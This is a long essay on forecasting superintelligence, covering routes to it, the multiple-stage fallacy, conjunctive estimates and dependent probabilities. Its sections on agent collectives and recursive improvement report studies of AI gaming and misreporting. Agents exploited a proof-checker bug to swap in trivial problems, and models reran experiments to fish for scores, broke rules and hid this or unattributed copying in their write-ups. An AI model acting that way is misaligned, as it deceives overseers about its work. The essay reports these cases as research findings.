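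Adding reasoning has already changed the pace of progress. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, spread in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began growing almost twice as fast in April of that year. The timing alone doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause, but OpenAI's loss figures support that explanation. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and the reasoning model o3 had 149, although their losses were about the same.

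For the same reason, a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress of those years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He writes that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

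There has also been some progress on getting models to learn after release. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This falls far short of learning a profession on the job, but developers seem to be improving this ability by adding to the current paradigm, which makes it slightly less likely that ASI will require replacing it.

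Two frictions matter most for this route. First, research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which matters even more for recursive improvement. Second, a system trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, a hypothesis Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only pre-Newtonian science, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If they are right, getting past the barrier might require systems that learn from raw observations and test their ideas in the physical world, which would limit their progress to the speed of physical experiments.

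In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. These results count strongly against the view that models only recombine what people have already worked out. They count less against the abstraction barrier, because people had posed the questions using existing concepts. A better test would be whether an AI can form a useful new scientific concept from raw data.

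Paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, as Genewein and colleagues admit. A forecaster can ask how often AI research has produced methods as important as deep learning, but there have been few such cases, and people will disagree about which ones count.

### Collectives of agents

A large group of AIs could be superintelligent even if none of its members was. Genewein and colleagues compare this to a research institute, which can solve problems that no single polymath could. People might design such a group, for example as a fully automated company, or it might grow out of a market in which AIs trade services.

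AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. An owner could enlarge an AI group within hours by starting more copies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AIs people can run may grow about 25-fold a year. Human organisations need layers of management partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee.

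But human groups also benefit from diversity, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. It isn't known how far giving the copies different instructions can make up for their similarity. Coordination also gets harder as the group grows, and a false but persuasive idea can spread through it. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the evaluation problem most vividly. Someone has to measure whether the group is really doing better, and agents under pressure to score well find the flaws in the measurement.

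In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions.

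The agents in this case shared a discovery rapidly, as a superintelligent group would have to, but the discovery was a way to cheat, and more agents would only have spread it further. This suggests that this route depends on good institutions as well as on having many agents, though a single simulation can't show how hard such institutions are to build.

### Recursive improvement

If AI can do AI research, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of this feedback loop and compare them to human evolution. The "genetic" form changes the AI's code or the design of its chips. The "memetic" form works through AI outputs, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions, which later models can use or learn from. In the "cooperative" form, specialised agents free up resources and use them to support more agents and further specialisation.

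Weak versions of the loop already exist. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. In November the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how companies use AI agents to write research code and run experiments. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

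*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether an AI can carry out a whole research project alone. The experiment centred on SDPO, a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI took two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, gave each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and asked them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

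GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for that and excluding improvements that broke the rules, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model was open about this in its write-up.

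Newer models also fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

Owen and Bye's conclusion that AI was far from automating AI research in October 2026 is reasonable, but Epoch AI's test covers only one invention. The result also matters less for the weaker forms of the loop, in which people choose the direction and AIs do most of the work. Researchers at Anthropic could work twice as fast with AI models that would fail the test. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

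The misleading write-ups may be the more important finding. An automated laboratory that drew false conclusions from its results would make slow progress however many experiments it ran. This is the evaluation problem, which Genewein and colleagues consider one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement.

### Does the growth last?

Some accounts of recursive improvement predict hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Thorstad objects that sustained hyperbolic growth is a very strong assumption because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest component tends to limit progress, and physical constraints eventually slow growth. Genewein and colleagues cite him and agree that the assumption is strong, noting that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity.

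A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and every doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. The next doubling is harder and takes more research work than the last. If it takes less than twice as much, the extra researchers more than make up for it and progress speeds up. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take the following times:

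| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.9 years |
| 2 times as much | 5 years |
| 3 times as much | 57 years |

So research can accelerate even as each step gets harder. The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is an increase of only about 15% per doubling, well below the threshold in the table. But they found much steeper increases in other parts of the economy, and AI software might resemble those more than it resembles chips.

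Genewein and colleagues respond to the same evidence by arguing that training additional human researchers takes years, while a company could start 18 times as many automated ones within hours or weeks. They add that this speeds up only the thinking. Automated researchers still have to wait for their experiments, which run on the same fixed supply of chips as the researchers themselves. My table's simple model ignores these limits, so its times are probably too short.

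Another difficulty is that some improvements only help much in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run with 100,000 times as much computing power 4 times as efficient. Some past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growing computing power, and that part would not continue if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson grants that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish their data, which could settle the matter.

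The strongest reply to Thorstad's objection seems to be that superintelligence requires only enough growth to get from automated researchers to ASI, and the curve can flatten after that. The objection is very damaging to forecasts of an unlimited explosion, but how much it lowers the probability of ASI depends on how many doublings ASI needs, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Almost any plausible rate of diminishing returns would allow three doublings, but if ASI needs thirty, the objection is serious.

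### Testing a list

Someone who wants to turn a list of routes into a probability should check whether the entries are separate events, whether they are equally detailed, whether they end at the same event, and whether a catch-all entry covers the routes nobody has named. None of the three lists passes all four checks, but they were written for other purposes.

| Test | Bostrom | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Genewein and colleagues |
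| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate events? | Mostly, though enhanced people could speed up AI | No, all three could happen together | No, by design |
| Equally detailed? | No, all of AI is one entry | Roughly | No, one entry covers every future paradigm |
| Same end event? | No, some paths lead to superintelligent people or organisations | Yes, AI that quickly passes humans | Yes, if a collective counts as one system |
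| Catch-all? | No | No | Only for unknown AI methods |

Genewein and colleagues say that their four routes do not block one another, that progress on one may help the others, and that all four will probably advance in parallel. Suppose that in 2033 a million copies of a model outperform every human organisation, and that the developer trained the model with 100 times today's computing power, using an architecture that AI systems had invented. All four routes would have contributed, and perhaps none would have been enough alone, so the result could not be credited to just one of them.

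Overlap between routes would be harmless if each could succeed or fail on its own, because the rule for the probability of at least one success allows for more than one, provided we know how the routes depend on each other. But "ASI arrives through scaling" has no clear meaning when scaling was one of four contributors. One forecaster might count the 2033 case under all four routes and another only under recursive improvement. They could then give very different probabilities for each route while agreeing completely about what will happen.

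One repair is to replace the routes with yes/no questions whose answers people could check afterwards. For example, did AI do most AI research before ASI arrived? Did ASI need a replacement for the pretrained neural network? The answers divide all futures with ASI into four cases that cannot overlap. With invented probabilities for ASI by 2040, a forecaster might write:

| | No replacement needed | Replacement needed |
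| --- | --- | --- |
| AI did most of the research first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| People did most of the research | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The forecaster can add these probabilities to get 0.50, which leaves 0.50 for no ASI by 2040. The 2033 case now has only one place in the table, but the forecaster still has to decide whether the new architecture counts as a replacement.

The number of routes depends on how finely a list divides them. "New paradigms" is one entry, but splitting it into brain-like chips, new architectures and new training methods would turn four routes into six without making superintelligence any more likely. Google DeepMind's list also starts from AGI, so any probability built from it is conditional on AGI and has to be multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives early enough.

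The yes/no questions remove the need for a separate AI catch-all, because even an unforeseen method falls into one of the four cases. The sum therefore includes every AI method, but a forecaster may still assign too little probability to methods they haven't thought of.

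## Estimating one route by multiplying its steps

To fill in the number for a single route in such a table, forecasters often list the steps the route requires, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. Critics suspect that these conjunctive estimates come out low almost regardless of the subject.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made an unusually detailed estimate of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won several prizes in forecasting tournaments. They split the event into ten steps and estimated its probability at 0.4%, far less than they had expected.

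### Ten steps to cheap AGI

The contest asked about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. They cap the cost at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. They also require the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043.

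This is a very different event from the arrival of superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly exclude "expensive superhuman AGI", so an ASI that cost $1,000 an hour to run could make scientific discoveries for years without meeting their criteria. A cheap system that did every job about as well as an ordinary worker would meet them without being superintelligent. Their 0.4% is therefore not an upper limit on the probability of ASI by 2043.

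Each probability in their list assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and mass-produce them | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
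| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the first step, they point to jobs that AI had failed to take over by 2023. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars in a decade, and hospitals were short of radiologists seven years after a leading AI researcher had advised against training any more. The argument for the second step is that people learn skilled jobs over 20 or 30 years, largely by trial and error. An AI chef that refines its technique after every soufflé can't make a hundred soufflés any faster than a human chef. If AGIs had to learn most jobs this way, algorithms invented in 2035 would come too late for 2043.

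For the robot step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a robot lasts about 20,000 hours. A $200,000 robot would then add $10 an hour to the cost of labour, and doing the physical share of a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year. They put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made. They think such a war would have a 75% chance of pushing transformative AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of failure (0.4 × 0.75).

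### The cost step

The 16% for running costs lowers the result more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, near the top of the range earlier researchers had considered. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour in bulk. Matching a brain would take between 100,000 and a million of these chips, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. For this step to succeed, the cost has to fall about 100,000-fold.

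Better chips could provide some of this, and AGIs that need less computing than a brain could provide the rest. For chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 50% probability to a tenfold improvement in value for money, 40% to a hundredfold one and 8% to a larger one. They are very unsure how much computing an AGI needs, so they spread the probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of what a brain uses or less to 100,000 times as much or more. They then add up the probabilities of all the combinations of chip improvement and computing needs that cost less than $25 an hour.

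This calculation is coarse because several combinations come to exactly $25, and the 16% excludes them. Including them would raise the step's probability to about 25% and the final result from 0.4% to 0.6%.

The even spread is also a strong assumption, because it gives a 50% chance that an AGI needs at least as much computing as a brain, which on their figures means hundreds of thousands of H100s per copy. No company could offer the models of 2026 to the public if each copy needed that much hardware. These models can't do everything a person can, but they already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work, which makes the upper half of the spread hard to believe.

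Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who disagree with a step to change it and multiply again. The first two changes in this table are obvious ones to try, the next two are tests Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ran themselves, and the last two show how much the remaining steps matter.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% |
| Cost step at 90% | 2.2% |
| Cost step at 90%, algorithms and learning at 95% each | 8.5% |
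| Cost step at 80%, robots and chips certain | 7.2% |
| First five steps doubled (up to 100%), no deliberate slowdown by people or AIs | 14% |
| Algorithms, learning and cost all certain | 10% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that it is hard to get above 10%, which is true if we accept their list of steps. Even someone who is certain about the algorithms, the learning and the cost gets only 10%, because AI would still need robots and factories to do nearly all work, and disasters could still derail it. Superintelligence doesn't require AI to do nearly all work. If we keep only the algorithm step and the five possible derailments, the same figures give 23%. This isn't an estimate for superintelligence either, since the algorithm step concerns roughly human abilities and the derailments concern a worldwide rollout. But it suggests that most of the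 gap between 23% and their 0.4% comes from requirements that a forecast of superintelligence could drop or loosen.

### Checking the steps in 2026

The deadline is still 17 years away, so it's too early to know whether the forecast was right. But events since 2023 can show whether individual steps now look easier or harder.

The cost step looks much easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to offer about 27% more computing per dollar each year. Genewein and colleagues use annual growth factors of 1.5 for chips and 3 for algorithms, which together make a dollar 4.5 times as productive each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall in cost would take a little under eight years and finish around 2031. If each tenfold fall took twice as long, it would finish by about 2038. These are trends, not measured prices, and an algorithm that makes training cheaper may reduce running costs by less.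 Even so, 16% now looks far too low, and something like 90% is defensible.

The learning step has split into two parts: learning from answers a computer can check, and learning on the job. In the first, developers can have a model make thousands of attempts at once, and they now train reasoning models in roughly this way. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that this method can take AI past the best humans in at least some fields without decades of practice. The board-game results that Ou reported suggest that learning on the job is still at an early stage. A forecast of ASI depends mainly on the first, intellectual part, but nearly all jobs also involve the second.

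For chip supply, the paper started from the roughly 20,000 wafers (silicon discs) a year that were being cut into Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023. Production would have to grow by 36% a year for 15 years in one of the middle cases, and by 85% a year in a case given a 5% chance of enough wafers. Genewein and colleagues put growth in chip spending at 150% a year. Spending isn't the same as wafers, and no industry could keep up that pace until 2038. But three or four years of such growth are a strong start, so the 46% estimate should probably be higher.

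Better AI can make robots more capable, but on its own it doesn't build the factories that produce them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that Tesla took 13 years to get from its first car to a million cars a year. A robot maker that started mass production in 2030 and grew as Tesla did would reach a million robots in 2043, when the paper's scenario requires 40 million. The time needed to expand manufacturing may now be the strongest reason to keep their forecast low, although it has little to do with whether superintelligence arrives.

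However, they expected the odds of regulation to rise as AGI came closer, and in 2026 even many people who work on AI want to slow it down. This may well justify a probability below 70% for the regulation step.

Forecasts of purely intellectual milestones have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its median dates for TED-AI, its top-expert milestone, forward by about a year and a half. This doesn't contradict 0.4% for transformative AGI, since TED-AI needs no robots and has no price limit. But if AI of that kind did arrive by 2030, several steps would become more likely, because there would be 13 years left to build factories and far less time for a war or a pandemic to intervene first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came at all, would come in the last few years before the deadline, and they tell readers who expect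 it within five or ten years to cut the derailment risks substantially.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to estimates like this one predates the paper. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to the "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

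By March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would survive the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against the 2% estimate than the win itself, because events with a 2% chance do happen. The gap suggests that Silver had pictured the later stages as they looked in the summer of 2015, not as they would look if Trump kept winning.

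Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in arguments of this kind:

1. People condition too little on earlier success. They should judge each stage as if all the previous ones had gone well, but an imagined surprise changes their minds much less than a real one does.
2. They overlook alternatives. If there are several ways to reach a stage, some items on the list may be unnecessary.
3. They avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

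The third mistake is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each really has a 97% chance. The plan then succeeds 74% of the time. A cautious forecaster who writes 80% for every step gets 11%. (An argument from many alternatives can go wrong in the opposite direction, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out.)

### One hidden factor

The first mistake matters most when a single cause affects several steps. Three steps that each have a 50% chance will all succeed 12.5% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

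Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose that a hidden factor is favourable half the time. When it is favourable each step has a 90% chance, and when it isn't each has a 10% chance. Anyone who looks at one step alone will correctly say 50%. But the chance that all three succeed is

(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365.

Multiplying gives the same answer if every probability takes account of what has already happened. The first step has a 50% chance. Its success makes it likely that the hidden factor is favourable, so the second has an 82% chance, and after two successes the third has an 89% chance. The product of the three is again 36.5%. A forecaster who keeps writing 50% ignores what the earlier successes reveal about the factor. With six steps, as in Silver's list, the product is 27% with the same hidden factor, instead of 1.6%. After four successes, the chance that the last two steps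 both succeed is 81%, not far from the market's 74%. The numbers for the factor are invented, but something as ordinary as how much Republican voters liked Trump could have linked the steps in this way.

For AGI, the obvious candidate is AI that speeds up research. If AI becomes very good at science and engineering before it meets the $25 bar, it could help find better algorithms, design cheaper chips and work out how to make robots. It would also make AGI arrive sooner, leaving less time for disasters.

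Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this possibility is unlikely. They point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped to design better computers, yet neither caused explosive growth. They also argue that brainpower isn't the bottleneck, because the world pays only a tiny fraction of its many millions of clever people to work on AI or chips. The historical examples are good evidence against a sudden jump. The argument about brainpower is weaker now, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

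A small chance of such a factor can outweigh everything else in the estimate. Suppose someone gives it 30%. In those worlds they put the five technical steps at 90%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 80%, and the chance of avoiding every derailment at 60%. Multiplying gives 28%. If they accept 0.4% for all other worlds, the overall probability is

(0.3 × 0.28) + (0.7 × 0.004) = 0.087.

That is more than 20 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the worlds they thought less likely. With these invented numbers, disagreeing about whether the factor should be 30% or 3% matters more than disagreeing about any single step.

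### Replies to the objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism. They admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they discuss Silver's mistake. They also answer each of Yudkowsky's three points, some better than others.

They say many of their figures differ from what they would give without conditioning. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, so they raised those probabilities. They lowered others, such as the probability of avoiding war, because Russia or China might attack a country that was about to make their workers and armies obsolete. They clearly did condition, but it is harder to tell whether they did it enough, since Yudkowsky's complaint is that people who try still fall short.

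They say the steps are general enough to cover nearly every alternative path. For example, "Someone invents the algorithms" could refer to any algorithms. They rule out only one path, a replacement for the silicon transistor. They put its probability at 0.3% by multiplying a 20% chance of a better device, a 5% chance that it is at least ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry can scale it up in time. This is itself a conjunctive estimate, though they also support it with a table of past transistor improvements that took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

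The defence is less convincing where the steps can compensate for one another. An extremely capable AGI might make do with clumsy robots, and very efficient software would need few new factories. Requiring every step to reach a fixed standard misses these cases. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for compensation within the cost step, where efficient software can offset expensive chips, but much less between steps. The effect of a derailment also depends on when the other steps are completed. A pandemic that delays progress by three years would cause the deadline to be missed if everything else were ready in 2042, but not if it were ready in 2035.

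Their best evidence on extreme probabilities is that the same method gives a high number for a later deadline. For 2100, they drop the learning step, since there would be plenty of time to practise, and put most of the other steps at 90% or more. The product is 41%. They were also willing to write 99% when they thought it was right.

They are more cautious about 2043. One of their principles is to avoid extreme confidence, and for several steps they say they find it hard to go above a certain figure, such as 80% for avoiding a war that causes a delay. Multiplying their estimates for the ten steps nevertheless leaves them 99.6% confident that the steps won't all happen. In an appendix they argue that 0.4% may be less extreme than it seems, because there are many more ways to fail than to succeed. They list 20 failures and two successes, which would suggest 2/22, or 9%, as a neutral starting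 point. They concede that someone who listed 20 successes and two failures could start from 91%. As with the Centre for Future Generations' grid, the number of scenarios on a list is very weak evidence about probability.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that the criticism mostly did not apply to his estimate. He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulated brain would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He saw only one serious path to revival, so there were no important alternatives to add. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he wanted cryonics to work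 and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. But he accepted that it is really hard to imagine a string of successes and fully account for how surprising they would be, and he called that a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a good example of the difficulty. By Kaufman's figures, getting a person frozen and keeping them frozen had only about a 3% chance of going well. If it did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case nearly all the later steps would seem more likely to succeed too. Kaufman's list had about 30 probabilities, and it is doubtful that anyone could adjust them all for such a change.

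Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, which he says works much better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions down all the time. Both are fair points, but a business can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figure for that step is already conditional on the earlier ones. There is no equivalent data on how often AGI becomes cheap once it has been invented.

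The simplest defence is that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so using it can't be a fallacy. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is unfortunate because it encourages dismissing an estimate just for having many steps. A critic should be able to say which step is unnecessary, or which probability should be higher given that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that people relying on intuition easily underestimate how much many requirements together lower a probability. Replacing the product with an intuitive estimate may therefore only exchange one bias for another.

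### Giving each step a range

Many forecasters would rather give a range for a step than a single number. Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay for an earlier contest, applied this idea to the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AGI that escapes human control. Froolow collected different people's probabilities for each step toward the catastrophe and combined them in many ways to produce a large set of synthetic forecasts. In about a third of these forecasts the risk was below 1%, and in about 8% it was above 35%.

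Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%. The lower figure comes from the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, which gives very small values much more influence than they have in an ordinary average.

The three-step example shows where such a gap comes from. If each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the other steps, there are eight equally likely combinations.

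| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Chance that all three steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The chance is below 10% in seven of the eight combinations, but the ordinary average is 12.5%, the same result as assigning 50% to each step and multiplying. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 3.2%.

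The main objection to Froolow's headline is that decisions should be based on the ordinary average. Suppose a ticket costs $10 and pays $100 if all three steps succeed. Someone who bought such tickets in many separate cases like this one would get back an average of $12.50 per ticket, so buying is a good bet. Someone who relied on the 3.2% figure would expect to get back only $3.20 and would refuse. Geometric means can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' opinions, but here the different values represent ways the world might be, and in one of them the chance that all three steps succeed is 72.9%.

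Froolow cared more about the spread than about either average, and the spread matters for some decisions. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, it may be worth a lot of effort to find out which kind we live in. But the same probability can come with very different spreads. A 10% risk could mean that half of all possible worlds have a 9% risk and half have 11%, or that one world in ten has a 91% risk and the rest have 1%. Which description is useful depends on what we could find out or change, so a spread taken from a survey of people's opinions may not be the one a decision-maker needs.

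So using ranges doesn't change a conjunctive estimate if the steps are independent, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Ranges change the estimate when the steps' probabilities rise and fall together. In the example, if the three steps are equally likely to be all at 90% or all at 10%, the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, as it did with the hidden factor. A simulation that draws each step separately misses this effect, however wide its ranges are.

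Something similar may have happened in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. The cost step and the chip step both depend on how much computing an AGI needs. If the cost step succeeds, their estimate implies a nearly two-thirds chance that an AGI needs no more than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing. Yet for the chip step they again spread the probability evenly, this time over seven requirements from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. They included the very large ones because training might take far more computing than running the finished AGIs. But if the cost step has succeeded, the number of wafers needed should be lower than that spread implies. Raising the chip step from 46% to 80% would increase the total from 0.4% to 0.7%, a much smaller change than revising the cost step makes.

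## Combining routes that depend on the same conditions

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to superintelligence gives a probability for that route alone. The combined probability of several routes depends heavily on whether they would fail for the same reasons.

Suppose there are five routes, A to E, whose chances of producing superintelligence by some date are 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. (These numbers are invented, and so are all the figures built on them below.)

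### How much the five numbers settle

For two routes, the exact rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding the two probabilities double-counts the futures in which both routes succeed, so we subtract the probability of those futures once. Inclusion–exclusion extends this to more routes. We add the probabilities of the single routes, subtract the probability of each pair succeeding together, add back the probability of each trio succeeding together, and keep alternating. For five routes, the formula has 31 terms, and 26 of them are probabilities that particular combinations all succeed, which hardly anyone could estimate directly.

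If the routes are independent, each of the 26 is just a product of the single probabilities, and the sum comes to

0.75 − 0.205 + 0.0255 − 0.00145 + 0.00003 = 0.569.

It is quicker to multiply the chances of failure, which gives the same answer:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.569.

However the routes are related, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of all five (or 100%, if that is lower). Here it ranges from 30%, if B, C, D and E succeed only in futures where A does too, to 75%, if no two routes ever succeed together. So two forecasters could agree on all five probabilities and still report 35% and 70% without either making a mistake.

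### One condition that every route needs

Now suppose that all five routes need the same thing, such as a growing supply of advanced chips, and that there is a 60% chance of getting it. Route A can succeed only if the condition holds, so its overall 30% means a 50% chance when it does (0.3 / 0.6). By the same calculation, the others have chances of 33%, 17%, 17% and 8% when the condition holds. If the routes are independent apart from this condition, the chance that at least one succeeds is

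0.6 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.67 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.92) = 0.47.

Taking the routes one at a time accounts for the ten points. Each row gives the chance that the route succeeds and all the routes above it fail.

| Route | Its own chance | Adds, if independent | Adds, with the shared condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 30.0 points | 30.0 points |
| B | 20% | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 10% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
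| D | 10% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| E | 5% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 56.9% | 47.3% |

With the shared condition, A's failure is evidence that the chips never came, which lowers B's chance from 20% to 14%. If A, B, C and D all fail, the chance that the condition holds drops from 60% to 26%, and E's chance drops from 5% to about 2%. The hidden factor in the Trump example worked the same way, except that each success made the next more likely.

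Adding five more routes with a 5% chance each raises the figure that assumes independence from 57% to 67%. If the new routes also need the chips, the figure that accounts for this shared condition rises only from 47% to 52%, and it can never pass 60%, however many such routes we add.

A route that doesn't need the condition adds much more to the total. If B could succeed without the chips, the total would be 53%, and further chip-dependent routes could raise it to at most 68%. Two new 5% routes that don't need the chips would add about as much to the original 47% as five that do.

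Most real conditions are less strict. Suppose a chip shortage would make every route one-sixth as likely to succeed. With the same five overall chances, the total is then 52%, about midway between the strict case and independence.

A forecaster who gives a technical route a 30% probability may be assuming, without saying so, that chips will be available. In that case all five numbers are conditional on chips being available, as is the combined 57%, and the overall probability is only 0.6 × 0.57, or 34%. The list of routes by Genewein and colleagues starts from AGI, so a probability based on it must likewise be multiplied by the probability of reaching AGI.

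### What real routes have in common

Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI. Most threaten more than one route, but few threaten all routes equally.

| Condition | Routes that most need it | Routes that escape, at least partly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More chips, energy and money | Scaling, large collectives | New paradigms that use less computing |
| Enough useful training data | Scaling | Collectives of existing models, new paradigms that learn from less |
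| Single AIs that can form new concepts | Scaling of single models | Collectives, new ways of learning |
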